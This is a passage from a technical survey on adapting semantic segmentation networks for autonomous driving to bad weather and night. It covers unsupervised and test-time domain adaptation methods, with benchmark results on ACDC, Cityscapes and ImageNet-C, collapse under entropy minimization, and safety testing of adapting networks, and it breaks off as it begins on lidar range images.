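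Labeling a few images from the target conditions may be a better use of effort than building a more elaborate teacher. Ramesh started with a network trained on Cityscapes, which scored 55.3 on thermal images, counting only the classes that the two datasets share. Fine-tuning on 20 labeled thermal images raised this to 66.0, and 50 images raised it to 77.2. When the network was first trained with varied image styles and then adapted to unlabeled thermal images, it scored 65.0 without thermal labels, 79.4 with 20 and 84.5 with 50, so 20 labels with adaptation gave a higher score than 50 without it.

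## Adapting to new conditions with unlabeled images before deployment

Unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) trains a network on labeled clear-weather images together with unlabeled images from the new conditions, such as a few drives in snow. However, a network trained only on clear images makes most of its mistakes in snow, where there are no labels to correct them. UDA methods either make the features of snowy images resemble those of clear ones or train the network on its own predictions for the snowy images.

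### Adversarial alignment

Adversarial alignment trains two networks against each other. One of them, the discriminator, receives features from the segmentation network. It learns to output a number $D$ close to 1 for features of source images and close to 0 for features of target images. The segmentation network meanwhile minimizes

$$\ell\big(f(x_S), y_S\big) - \lambda \log D\big(F(x_T)\big)$$

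where $x_S$ is a source image with labels $y_S$, $F(x_T)$ stands for the features of a target image, and $\lambda$ is a weight. The first term is small when the network labels clear images correctly, and the second is small when the discriminator takes snowy features for clear ones. If training succeeds, the discriminator can only guess.

This reduces the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, but it does not ensure that each class has the same features in both sets of images. Suppose features can take only two values, A and B. In the clear images, 60% of the pixels are road, all with feature A, and 40% are sidewalk, all with feature B. The snowy images come from narrower streets, with 40% road and 60% sidewalk. A correct network gives feature A to 40% of the snowy pixels, and the discriminator can use the difference from 60% to tell the two sets apart. A network that swaps the classes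 gives feature A to all the snowy sidewalk and B to all the snowy road. The proportions then match those in the clear images, but every snowy pixel is mislabeled. Even the most accurate network that matches the proportions must give feature A to 60% of the snowy pixels, which means mislabeling a third of the sidewalk.

Real networks start from features that already separate many classes, so a complete swap is unlikely, but early results in bad weather were still poor. In *A Study on Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation*, Schwonberg, Werner and colleagues (2024) list scores for two adversarial methods used to adapt networks from Cityscapes to ACDC. AdaptSegNet, which aligns both features and predictions, scored 33.4 mIoU, and ADVENT, which aligns maps of the network's uncertainty, scored 32.7. DeepLabv2 scored 38.0 without any adaptation.

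### Self-training on mixed images

Most recent methods use self-training, in which the network learns from pseudo-labels on the target images. The simplest version trains a network on the source images, uses it to label the target images once, and trains a new network on both sets. *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?* (Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman, 2025) tested this version with a DINOv2 backbone, using labeled game images from GTAV and unlabeled images from Cityscapes. The simple version scored 73.6 on Cityscapes, compared with 71.8 without adaptation and 79.8 for a modern method whose teacher network keeps improving during training.

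Modern methods also mix the two domains. In DACS, an influential method from 2021, a program chooses some of the classes in a labeled source image, cuts out their pixels and pastes them into a target image:

$$\tilde x = M \odot x_S + (1-M) \odot x_T, \qquad \tilde y = M \odot y_S + (1-M) \odot \hat y_T$$

The mask $M$ is 1 at the pasted pixels and 0 elsewhere, and $\hat y_T$ is the teacher's pseudo-label. For example, a bus pasted from a sunny Cityscapes image onto a snowy road keeps its correct label at every pixel. The network therefore gets reliable labels in unfamiliar surroundings, even when the pseudo-labels are poor.

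The pasted pixels have full weight in the loss. The other pixels are pseudo-labeled, and each has a weight equal to the fraction of the target image's pixels on which the teacher is confident. FixMatch instead drops uncertain pixels individually. With one weight for the whole image, wrong labels get almost full weight when the teacher is confident on most pixels. Pasting also ignores the layout of the scene, so vehicles can end up in the sky, as *ICM* points out.

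### DAFormer, HRDA and MIC

Three successive methods from one research group set the standard for several years. DAFormer (2022) replaced the usual convolutional network with a transformer and introduced rare-class sampling, which first picks a class, favoring those that cover few pixels in the source data, and then picks a source image that contains it. Images with trains or riders therefore come up much more often than they would if images were drawn uniformly. DAFormer also has a loss that keeps the network's features close to those learned on ImageNet.

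Training on whole images at full resolution takes too much memory, but a small crop can leave out the street around a distant traffic light, and shrinking the image blurs the light. HRDA (2022) processes a large crop at low resolution and a small one at high resolution, and learns which to rely on in each part of the image.

MIC (2023) also trains the student on target images with random patches blanked out, covering about 70% of each image. The student must reproduce the labels that the teacher assigned to the complete image, so it has to infer the labels of hidden patches from the surrounding areas. This could help in snow, where a strip that looks like road is probably a sidewalk if it lies between a row of houses and a row of parked cars.

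After training on labeled Cityscapes images and unlabeled ACDC images, DAFormer scored 55.4 on the ACDC test set, HRDA 68.0 and MIC 70.4. The best method that Sakaridis and colleagues tested in 2021 had scored 45.7. HRDA also scored higher than RefineNet, an older network that Leta and colleagues list at 65.3 when trained on ACDC's labels, but it was still 7 points below HRNet trained with labels.

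Much of the remaining error was in large, plain surfaces. In the per-class scores that Wei and colleagues list, DAFormer's IoU was only 58.4 for road and 51.3 for sky. HRDA raised these to 88.3 and 85.9, which accounts for about a quarter of its total improvement. According to *ICM*, even MIC fails on snow-covered sidewalks and confuses sky, vegetation and buildings on dark nights. Such classes have no distinctive shape, so a network has to recognize them by texture, which snow and darkness remove.

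### A clear photograph of the same place

A network trained on Cityscapes predicts labels more reliably for a clear-day photograph of a street than for a snowy photograph of the same street. Its clear-day predictions can therefore serve as labels for the snowy image, though only weak ones, because the two views never match exactly. Refign (2023) aligns the two views, then uses the clear one to correct the snowy image's pseudo-labels. CMA (2023) instead trains the network to produce similar features for both.

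*Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Refign, which uses the clear views, raised DAFormer's test score from 55.3 to 65.5 and HRDA's from 68.0 to 72.1. With DAFormer, the IoU for sky rose from 45.8 to 95.7 and for road from 56.9 to 89.5. These two classes account for more than 40% of DAFormer's gain. Cars gained only 1.3 points, as one would expect, because a car in the snowy image is usually absent from the clear one. The method requires no annotation, but it does require a second drive, which is little extra work for vehicles that cover the same routes every day.

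Wang and colleagues' own method starts from Refign and changes which classes the program pastes. Earlier methods followed a fixed rule, such as easy classes first or only hard ones. Here a small network ranks the classes repeatedly during training and learns from a reward. For class $c$ the reward is

$$r_c = \cos\big(a_c^S, a_c^T\big) + \lambda \sum_{k \neq c} \Big(1 - \cos\big(a_c^T, a_k^T\big)\Big)$$

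where $a_c^S$ and $a_c^T$ are the average features of the class in the source and target images, and $\cos$ measures their similarity. The reward is high when snowy road resembles clear road but not snowy sidewalk. Classes that have earned little so far count for more, which keeps common classes from dominating. No target labels are necessary, but the program finds the target pixels of each class from the network's own predictions, so a consistently mislabeled class can still earn a high reward.

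The improvement over Refign is small. With HRDA, the score rose from 72.1 to 72.9 on the test images and from 71.1 to 72.7 on the validation images. With DeepLabv2, it rose by 10.7 points on the test images but only 0.3 on the validation images. Refign's two DeepLabv2 scores probably come from different versions of the network, because its IoU for road was 91.5 on the validation images and 49.5 on the test images.

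### Adapting large pretrained backbones

DAFormer, HRDA and MIC used backbones pretrained on ImageNet. Wei and colleagues' Rein-A instead starts from a large pretrained model and Rein-G, their small set of trainable corrections to a frozen backbone. Its training combines four parts:

1. The student trains on labeled source images in the ordinary way.
2. It trains on mixed images, as in DACS. The segmentation head normally predicts whole objects, but pasting often cuts objects apart, so this part of the loss treats each pixel separately.
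3. It receives target images with hidden patches and has to reproduce the teacher's object outlines and classes.
4. SAM2 outlines the objects in each target image, and an additional module assigns them classes. The result serves as a second set of pseudo-labels with more accurate boundaries.

The program computes SAM2's outlines before training, and the finished network does not need them. From GTAV to Cityscapes, Rein-A reached 78.2 mIoU, while Rein-G, which uses no target images, reached 71.9. Weaker backbones gained more. CLIP rose 9.6 points, from 62.4 to 72.0, while the larger DINOv2 rose 5.1.

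With DINOv2-L, the full method scored 76.9. Without SAM2's outlines it scored 71.8, only 1.1 points above Rein-G, which used no target images. It scored 71.6 without the mixed images and 74.4 without the hidden patches. The outlines are essential to this design but not to adaptation in general, since *VFM-UDA++* (Englert and Dubbelman, 2025) reached 79.8 on the same task with DINOv2-L and no outlines.

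VFM-UDA++ trains the whole backbone at a low learning rate and adds a module that supplies features at several resolutions. It also penalizes the student when its features move away from those of the original DINOv2, on both source and target images. This replaces a similar loss in DAFormer, which relies on source labels and ImageNet features and does not suit the new backbones. With a medium-sized DINOv2, the new loss raised the score from 78.1 to 79.1, whereas DAFormer's loss lowered it to 74.0.

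Englert and Dubbelman then used much more data: 59,367 labeled synthetic images from three datasets and 41,356 unlabeled real images from five. VFM-UDA++ rose to 82.2, while MIC fell from 75.9 to 73.7. The VFM-UDA++ architecture scored 85.0 when trained on Cityscapes labels, but only 83.0 when trained on real labels from every dataset except Cityscapes. Part of the gap between 82.2 and 85.0 may therefore come from labeling conventions, such as whether annotators outline a whole fence or its separate bars.

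More varied target images can improve results on one dataset and worsen them on another. In a test with an earlier version of the method and labels only from GTAV, using all five real datasets as the target instead of Cityscapes lowered the Cityscapes score from 77.1 to 73.4. The same change raised the score from 61.3 to 63.0 on WildDash2, a varied and difficult driving dataset that was not in the training data. Adding more labeled synthetic data made the drop on Cityscapes much smaller. A developer may therefore want a narrower collection of target images for a vehicle that will drive in a single city than for a vehicle that will drive across a continent.

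Newer designs bring modest gains. *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses DINOv3 to compute a typical feature vector for each class and reports gains of 1.3 and 1.4 points over strong baselines in two tests of adapting from synthetic to real images. *ICM* divides a bad-weather image into 64 patches and copies pixels from patches where the teacher is confident into less certain patches of the same class. The network must still give the same answer for the altered image, so it learns that wet and dry parts of a sidewalk belong to the same class. This added 1.3 to 2 points on ACDC and brought the score to 75.7. *ICM* calls this the best result so far, but Rein-A had already reported 78.4 with a much larger backbone.

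### What adaptation still adds

Rein-A's score of 78.4 is less impressive as evidence for adaptation because Rein-G scored 77.6 on the same ACDC test images without training on any ACDC images. The gap seems larger on the validation images, where Rein-A's best score was 76.9 and Rein-G with DINOv2 scored 71.9 to 72.5. Wei and colleagues do not name the backbone used for the 77.6 or the 76.9, so the benefit of adaptation could be less than one point or about five.

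Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman measured this benefit directly by training the VFM-UDA++ architecture with DINOv2-L on various labeled datasets, with and without adaptation to unlabeled Cityscapes images. They also tested every network on WildDash2 to see whether adapting to Cityscapes made it perform worse on other data. SYNTHIA, UrbanSyn and SynScapes are synthetic datasets.

| Labeled training data | Cityscapes, no adaptation | Cityscapes, UDA | WildDash2, no adaptation | WildDash2, UDA |
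|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTAV | 71.8 | 79.8 | 65.5 | 69.0 |
| GTAV, SYNTHIA, SynScapes | 75.9 | 80.8 | 67.2 | 70.0 |
| GTAV, SYNTHIA, UrbanSyn | 79.7 | 81.5 | 67.3 | 70.7 |
| The same, then 186 Cityscapes images | 83.0 | 85.1 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| BDD100K | 77.7 | 80.3 | 67.9 | 70.4 |
| BDD100K, Mapillary, ACDC | 83.0 | 82.7 | 73.9 | 74.7 |
| The same, then 186 Cityscapes images | 83.5 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 73.8 |

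Adaptation raised the Cityscapes score by 8.0 points when the model was trained on GTAV alone. The gain fell to 1.8 points with two more synthetic datasets, including UrbanSyn, and adaptation slightly lowered the score when the model was trained on three varied real datasets. A few labeled target images could also help more than adaptation. A model trained on the synthetic data that included UrbanSyn scored 83.0 after fine-tuning on 186 labeled Cityscapes images and 81.5 after adaptation without labels. Combining fine-tuning and adaptation gave 85.1, the same as using all 2,975 labeled images.

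Englert and colleagues conclude that UDA is not essential for autonomous driving and works best as a fallback when the labeled data may not cover the target. Their results also give a good reason to keep it: a developer without target labels can't tell which synthetic dataset is better, and adaptation reduces the loss in performance from choosing the worse one. Replacing UrbanSyn with SynScapes lowered the unadapted network's score by 3.8 points but the adapted network's by only 0.7.

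The study's target was Cityscapes, a clear-weather dataset, so it does not measure how much unlabeled images of snow or darkness help. Schwonberg and colleagues also point out that DINOv2's makers used Cityscapes to find similar images for pretraining. The backbone may therefore have been partly adapted to Cityscapes already, which would make UDA look less useful than it would be in a place or condition that the pretraining missed.

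Schwonberg and colleagues avoided DINOv2 and tested a shift in weather alone. They trained each network on ACDC's labeled clear images and adapted it separately to fog, rain, snow and night. The table gives the average mIoU over the four conditions. ResNet-101 and MiT-B5 had ordinary ImageNet pretraining, while EVA02-L is a large pretrained vision model.

| Backbone | No adaptation | AdaptSegNet | ADVENT | DACS | DAFormer | MIC |
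|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 50.6 | 52.6 | 51.3 | 55.7 | 54.9 | – |
| MiT-B5 | 58.1 | – | – | – | 61.1 | 68.4 |
| EVA02-L | 72.5 | 71.5 | 70.1 | 73.4 | 69.2 | – |

Adaptation helped the older backbones, by as much as 10 points with MIC. But EVA02-L without adaptation beat every adapted older network, and only DACS improved it further. DACS raised EVA02-L's score by 3.7 points in snow and 1.2 in fog, and made no difference in rain. All four methods made EVA02-L worse at night, by 1.4 points with DACS, perhaps because its first pseudo-labels were least reliable on night images.

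These results don't rule out a larger benefit from methods designed for such backbones. Schwonberg and colleagues deliberately left each method's settings unchanged, including DAFormer's ImageNet loss, which was 5 to 10 times higher with EVA02-L than with MiT-B5. They did not test MIC with EVA02-L. For a strong backbone, it seems reasonable to expect a small gain from unlabeled bad-weather images, and to check that the gain is real before using the adapted network.

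That check requires some labeled target images, which can also be used for training. *TC-ADA* (Yan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reached 77.66 mIoU with only 25 of ACDC's 1,600 training images labeled, compared with 77.72 for training on all the labels. At 3.3 hours per image, that is about 80 hours of annotation instead of 5,300. The comparison somewhat favors *TC-ADA*, because it also used labeled source images and the unlabeled target images, while the network trained on all the ACDC labels had no labeled source images.

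Yan and colleagues' program chooses the 25 images in a single round. It compares the images' DINOv3 features, both overall and in eight regions, and repeatedly picks an image that differs from those already chosen but isn't an outlier. It also favors images in which a network adapted without labels detects rare classes with high confidence.

### Missing classes, tuned settings and clear-weather accuracy

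Unlabeled images from a few drives may lack a class. Suppose no snowy image contains a motorcycle. Any motorcycle label the teacher assigns to a snowy pixel is then wrong, and training on it teaches the student to predict motorcycles that aren't there. Motorcycles pasted from the source images have correct labels, but they look as they do in sunny weather, so the network may learn to recognize motorcycles only when they look that way. Adversarial alignment can also map part of the snowy background onto motorcycles.

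Cityscapes and ACDC share the same 19 classes, so the standard benchmark does not test this case. But adaptation can make a model fail on a class even when the target images contain it. When Wei and colleagues trained all the weights of DINOv2-L instead of only Rein-G and the head, the IoU for bicycles fell from 65.7 to 0.3. Mean IoU fell by 5.4 points, 3.4 of them due to bicycles. A developer without target labels could not have measured this failure, though a sudden drop in the number of predicted bicycles might have been a warning.

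Published scores can also benefit from labels that a developer would not have. Wei and colleagues compared 15 combinations of loss weights on ACDC's labeled validation images and used the best one in their experiments. The scores ranged from 70.5 to 76.9 and averaged 74.5. Two of the 15 fell below the 71.9 that Rein-G reached using DINOv2-L and no target images. A hidden test set does not solve this, because the validation labels come from the same roads, camera and weather as the test images. A fairer procedure would choose the settings on one target, such as fog, and use them unchanged on another, such as snow.

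A network that adapts to snow may get worse on clear days. Continued training on the labeled source images should limit this loss, but source-free adaptation cannot use those images. There is little evidence on how large the loss is. Adaptation raised the WildDash2 score in all seven of Englert and colleagues' comparisons, but they adapted to a clear-weather dataset. Schwonberg and colleagues tested their ACDC-adapted networks on Cityscapes, where DACS with EVA02-L scored 75.8, but they give no score for the same network before adaptation. Neither Wei and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report how their ACDC-adapted networks perform on clear Cityscapes images. Measuring this would require no new annotation, because Cityscapes already has labeled validation images.

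## Adapting the network while it is in use

A car can drive into fog on a road where nobody has collected images, so the network cannot be adapted to those conditions before deployment. Test-time adaptation (TTA) can still adapt it using the unlabeled images arriving from the camera. The simplest form of TTA keeps the trained weights fixed and corrects a set of stored averages.

### Re-estimating the normalization statistics

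Many convolutional networks contain batch normalization layers, which keep each channel of features in a standard range. The layer subtracts the channel's mean $\mu$ and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$, normally using values from the training images. Suppose a channel has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in clear-weather training images, and fog changes them to 3 and 1. A value of 4 is then high for a foggy image, but the layer computes (4 − 5)/2 = −0.5, so later layers process the feature as if it were weak. Using the statistics of the foggy images would give (4 − 3)/1 = +1.

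Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, estimate new statistics $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ from $n$ incoming images and mix them with the training statistics $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s^2$:

$$\bar\mu = (1-w)\,\mu_s + w\,\mu_t, \qquad \bar\sigma^2 = (1-w)\,\sigma_s^2 + w\,\sigma_t^2, \qquad w = \frac{n}{N+n}$$

The number $N$ sets how many images the training statistics count for. With $N = 16$ and $n = 8$, the layer in the example would output −0.19, which is still far from +1. A smaller $N$ corrects more of the error but relies on averages from very few images. When the group used only the new statistics ($N = 0$), ResNet-50 needed about eight images to beat its unadapted score on ImageNet-C. With 16 to 32 images, its mean corruption error fell from 76.7% to about 62%. Mixing in the training statistics lowered the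 error to 71.4% with just one image.

In these tests, each batch contained a random selection of objects with the same corruption. Consecutive frames from a car show nearly the same street, so their averages reflect the street as well as the fog. Averaging over a longer drive would reduce this problem, but the statistics would then adjust more slowly when the weather changes.

The correction also helps less with modern backbones. It lowered the corruption error of a large ResNeXt from 66.6% to 56.7%, but made no real difference when the same network had been pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. Vision transformers such as DINOv2 use layer normalization, which computes its statistics from each input, so they have no stored averages to correct.

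### Tent and the entropy of predictions

Tent re-estimates the statistics and also trains the network during use. After normalization, each channel has a learned scale and a learned shift. Tent updates only these, which make up less than 1% of the parameters, to reduce the average entropy of the predictions. For one image with class probabilities $p_c$, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

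It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. The program predicts the classes for a batch and then takes one training step, so the update affects only later batches.

In the Tent paper, Wang and colleagues justify this loss by showing that confident predictions are more often correct and that stronger corruption raises entropy. Tent's error on ImageNet-C was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for corrected statistics alone.

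The entropy formula contains no label, so training on it can strengthen wrong answers as readily as right ones. Suppose the network gives "truck" a probability of 0.6 and "car" 0.4, so the entropy is 0.67. Raising "truck" to 0.9 lowers the entropy to 0.33. If the object is a car, the probability of the correct answer has fallen from 0.4 to 0.1, but the loss has improved as much as it would have if the object were a truck. Tent can still help because all images share the updated parameters, so correct predictions can outweigh wrong ones. It is unlikely to help when most predictions are wrong. A network trained on handwritten digits misread 71.3% of photographed house numbers, and Tent raised that error to 79.8%.

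Entropy minimization also pushes harder on fairly confident predictions than on uncertain ones. For two classes, the push on the difference between their scores is twice as strong at a confidence of 0.9 as at 0.6. In *Adaptive Dual Uncertainty Optimization*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) observed a similar imbalance in 3D detection from a single camera. Entropy minimization greatly raised the scores of objects the detector was already confident about but barely raised low scores, so the detector kept missing those objects. Their alternative gives uncertain objects more weight and encourages smooth surfaces in the estimated depth. It improved average precision for cars by 2.2 points over earlier methods on artificially corrupted KITTI images.

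### Collapse on long streams

A network that classifies every image as a truck with complete certainty has zero prediction entropy. Tent can move a network toward this state, called collapse, because changes to the shared scales and shifts can favor one class in every image.

Short tests can miss collapse. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduced Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), a test with 7.5 million images per run, equivalent to almost nine days of recording at ten images per second. Each image has two ImageNet-C corruptions, one of which fades as the other grows stronger, with severities chosen so that an unadapted ResNet-50 would have constant accuracy throughout a run. The table gives average accuracy.

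| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Corrected statistics | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

ETA does not learn from images whose predictions have entropy above 40% of the maximum or resemble the average of earlier predictions. With two classes, the entropy threshold would be 0.28, so ETA would ignore the 0.6/0.4 prediction. Confident mistakes still pass the filter, and ETA collapsed at medium and hard difficulty. EATA adds a penalty for moving away from the original weights. This prevented collapse with ResNet-50, but with a vision transformer EATA scored 38.5% at medium difficulty, below the unadapted network's 42.0%.

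CoTTA uses a teacher whose weights are averaged over time, as in semi-supervised learning, and restores a random 0.1% of the network's weights to their original values at every step. Its performance still fell below that of the unadapted network at all three difficulty levels. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that newer methods with averaged teachers also degrade over long streams.

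RDumb uses ETA's filtered loss but restores the original weights after every 1,000 batches of 64 images. It gave the best result at every difficulty, which calls into question how much the more elaborate methods achieved. However, accuracy drops immediately after each reset, and the best interval depends on how quickly conditions change.

Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reset only when predictions become more concentrated on a few classes than their running average. They restore the layers nearest the output first, and more layers when the concentration is higher. They report a 44% improvement over the best earlier method on CCC's hard streams, but this is a relative gain on a test where RDumb classified fewer than 10% of images correctly. In driving, this rule could cause unnecessary resets, because an empty highway also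 produces predictions of only a few classes. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) also reports better results than periodic resets at every interval it tested. New methods should therefore have to beat periodic resetting, but it may not be the best available defense.

### Feature compression and CAMA

Another defense rewards varied predictions across a batch. *Mint* (Bao, Deng and He, 2025) helps explain why this is necessary. It found that corruption makes CLIP's image features more alike, both within and between classes. Across 76 conditions on CIFAR-100-C, the spread between the classes' average features had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy.

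In *CAMA*, Kang and Guo (2026) connect this feature compression to collapse. CLIP chooses the class whose text vector is most similar to the image vector. When all the image vectors point in nearly the same direction, the class whose text vector is closest to that direction has an advantage for every image, and entropy minimization increases that advantage. They prove that if every image in a batch ranks the same class first, that class's average probability is at least $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the mean entropy. When $L$ falls to 0.1, the average is at least 90%.

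The proof describes an extreme case. On the ten-class streams where Tent later collapsed, unadapted CLIP still classified 44% of images correctly, so it cannot have ranked one class first for all of them. The measurements support the same mechanism in milder cases. The average similarity between features was 0.92 for CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise, compared with 0.79 for clean images. As Tent adapted the model, the features became even more alike, until it predicted the same class for every image in the stream.

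CAMA minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H(p_i) + \lambda\,\text{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,\pi)$$

where $p_i$ is the prediction for image $i$ in a batch of $B$, $\bar p$ is the batch's average prediction, and $\pi$ is an estimate of how common each class is. Suppose a batch contains one car and one truck, $\pi$ gives each class 0.5, and $\lambda$ is 2. If the network gives each correct class a probability of 0.9, the mean entropy is 0.33, the second term is zero, and the loss is 0.33. If it gives "truck" 0.99 for both images, the mean entropy is only 0.06 but the loss is 1.33. Entropy alone would favor the collapsed answer.

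An equivalent form of the loss maximizes the batch's mutual information, $H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_i H(p_i)$, and pulls $\bar p$ toward a sharpened version of $\pi$. Mutual information is high when individual predictions are confident but differ from one another. Alone, it cannot prevent collapse, because it is zero whenever all the predictions are identical, regardless of the class.

To estimate $\pi$, the program ranks the classes for each image in the first few batches without updating the network. A class gets a weight of 1 for first place, 1/2 for second place and so on. The program averages these weights and evens them out somewhat. It uses ranks because they are less affected than probabilities when the network exaggerates one class's lead over the others. On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy was 79.5% with this estimate, 68.0% with the network's average probabilities and 79.6% with the true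 class frequencies. The program also sets $\lambda$ during this step so that neither part of the loss dominates training, and reduces it when the batch is small relative to the number of classes.

Kang and Guo's guarantee covers the worst case, in which every image gets the same prediction. If $\lambda$ is greater than 1, the loss has a single minimum, where each class has a probability proportional to $\pi_c^{\lambda/(\lambda-1)}$. Since every $\pi_c$ is positive, every class keeps some probability, whereas plain entropy minimization puts all of it on one class. The guarantee does not ensure that predictions are correct, and it is weak when $\lambda$ is close to 1. At $\lambda = 1.1$, a class twice as common as another in $\pi$ would get about 2,000 times the other's probability.

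The table gives accuracies for CLIP with a medium-sized vision transformer.

| Test images | No adaptation | Tent | Best earlier method | CAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, all corruptions | 61.2% | 62.0% | 73.9% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10-C, noise | 44.7% | 24.0% | 64.9% | 71.3% |
| CIFAR-10-C, weather | 76.5% | 84.8% | 85.3% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR-100-C, all corruptions | 35.8% | 38.0% | 44.5% | 48.8% |
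| ImageNet-C, all corruptions | 24.5% | 25.2% | 32.4% | 34.9% |

CAMA had the highest accuracy in 20 of 21 combinations of seven models and three benchmarks. Tent collapsed on six of the models, assigning an average of 61% to 96% of the images to one class. Tent improved accuracy under simulated weather, which compressed the features much less than noise did. These results suggest that, for driving, collapse is a greater danger in grainy night images than in daytime fog.

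The main tests reset each network whenever the corruption changed. A car would have to detect the change itself to do this. Without resets, CAMA's accuracy over all 15 corruptions in sequence stayed within 0.6 points of its result in the main tests on CIFAR-10-C and rose to 50.7% on CIFAR-100-C. However, CAMA needs a memory of earlier images when similar classes appear close together in time, as they do in video. CAMA also fixes its estimate $\pi$ after the first batches, so the estimate could become outdated when a car leaves a city for a highway.

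### Settings, computing time and the source of the gains

Published gains often depend on settings that a developer could not choose without labels. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) compared ten methods and found that choosing good settings was very difficult. The benefit also depended on the starting network, and no method handled every kind of shift. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and Trzciński, 2024) tested ways of choosing the settings without test labels. Only one adaptation method was robust to this choice, and it reset the network at every step. The only consistently reliable ways to choose settings needed a few labeled test images or the pretraining data.

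Most comparisons also let the next images wait until adaptation has finished. In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) measured what happens when images keep arriving. In their strictest test, batches of 64 ImageNet-C images arrived about as fast as an unadapted ResNet-50 could process them, and skipped batches counted as errors. When time was unlimited, CMF, which blends the adapted weights with a slowly updated copy of the original ones, was the most accurate method for 10 of the 15 corruptions.

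| Method | Time per batch | Batches processed | Accuracy on processed batches | Accuracy on all batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 39 ms | 100% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Corrected statistics | 41 ms | 97% | 31.7% | 30.8% |
| Tent | 97 ms | 41% | 40.3% | 16.6% |
| ETA | 98 ms | 41% | 45.6% | 18.7% |
| CMF | 160 ms | 25% | 46.0% | 11.5% |

Correcting the statistics adds only about 2 ms, while the other three methods spend most of their extra time computing weight updates. CMF lost 211 of 240 timed comparisons with various deadlines, delay penalties and computing budgets. When batches arrived a quarter as often, the ranking was almost the same as with unlimited time. The test resembles a server handling dozens of cameras more than a car, where a camera recording ten images per second would take 6.4 seconds to fill one batch. Smaller batches would shorten that wait but make the statistics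 less reliable.

In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared more than 20 methods in one codebase and found that stronger training was not the main source of improvement. One method, TPT, makes altered copies of a test image, keeps those with the most confident predictions, and adjusts the text prompt to make their average prediction more confident. Using 20 training steps instead of one raised its accuracy from 52.0% to 56.1% but took 15 times as long. Using more copies with a single step added 3.8 points, and filtering out unconfident copies added about 3. For a similar method, TPS, using more copies added 7.5 points and filtering added 7.8, while extra training steps added less than one.

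The best method also depends on the shift. On ImageNet-C, DeYO, which adapts normalization layers and filters its training images, raised CLIP's accuracy from 25.5% to 35.0%. On natural shifts such as sketches, DeYO gained less than a point, while TPS, which adjusts the text vectors of the classes, gained almost 6. OnZeta, which tracks class frequencies without updating CLIP's weights, reached 29.4% on ImageNet-C, more than Tent's 26.9%. Updating weights is therefore not always necessary, and it risks a collapse in accuracy that the alternatives avoid. When Huang and colleagues let TPT accumulate its updates instead of resetting after every image, accuracy fell below 10% within 2,000 images and eventually to about 3%.

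### Safety testing of a changing network

A manufacturer tests a network with one set of weights, but Tent changes some of them after every batch. Two cars of the same model could react differently to the same pedestrian because they had driven through different weather. To reproduce a failure, investigators would need the weights at the time it happened or the images that led up to it. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) adds that errors can accumulate and that developers must define when to return to an earlier version.

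*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) argues that undoing each update after the prediction theoretically leaves the base network unaltered, so the full set of tests need not be repeated after every update. But the prediction still comes from temporarily altered weights, so the original tests must include the update procedure.

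If updates accumulate, testers also need long recordings with changing conditions. ETA scored 43.8% on an earlier benchmark a tenth as long as CCC and showed no sign of collapse there. High confidence during a test does not rule out collapse, because collapse raises confidence. Running a frozen copy alongside the adapting network could reveal large disagreements, but successful adaptation also causes disagreement, and the copy needs extra computing time. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a way to monitor the risk of a changing network without labels.

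Stopping adaptation can also be unsafe. Sreeram and colleagues gave each method one second of extra computing time per corruption and then froze the network. Five of the six methods that train weights then classified only 0.1% of images correctly, which is chance level for 1,000 classes, because their normalization statistics came from too few batches. SHOT-IM, which kept the training statistics, stayed at 32.2%. An emergency reset must therefore restore the original normalization statistics as well as the weights.

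## Labeling lidar point clouds in bad weather and with few labels

Most of the methods described so far were developed for camera images, in which every pixel has neighbors at fixed positions. A lidar scan is a list of roughly 100,000 points, each with three coordinates and the strength of its echo. A network has to arrange these points before it can compare neighbors, and the arrangement affects how much fog and snow harm the network's performance.

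### 3D cells and range images

Cell-based networks divide the space around the car into small cubes called voxels, typically 5 to 10 cm wide. MinkowskiNet (MinkNet), the usual baseline, applies 3D filters only to cubes that contain points, since nearly all cubes are empty.

Range-image networks flatten the scan into a picture, so that they can use fast 2D filters. As Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards Generalized Range-View LiDAR Segmentation in Adverse Weather*, a point at $(x, y, z)$ and distance $d$ from the sensor goes to column $u$ and row $v$:

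$$u = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\text{atan2}(y, x)}{\pi}\right) W, \qquad v = \left(1 - \frac{\arcsin(z/d) + \phi_{\text{down}}}{\phi_{\text{up}} + \phi_{\text{down}}}\right) H$$

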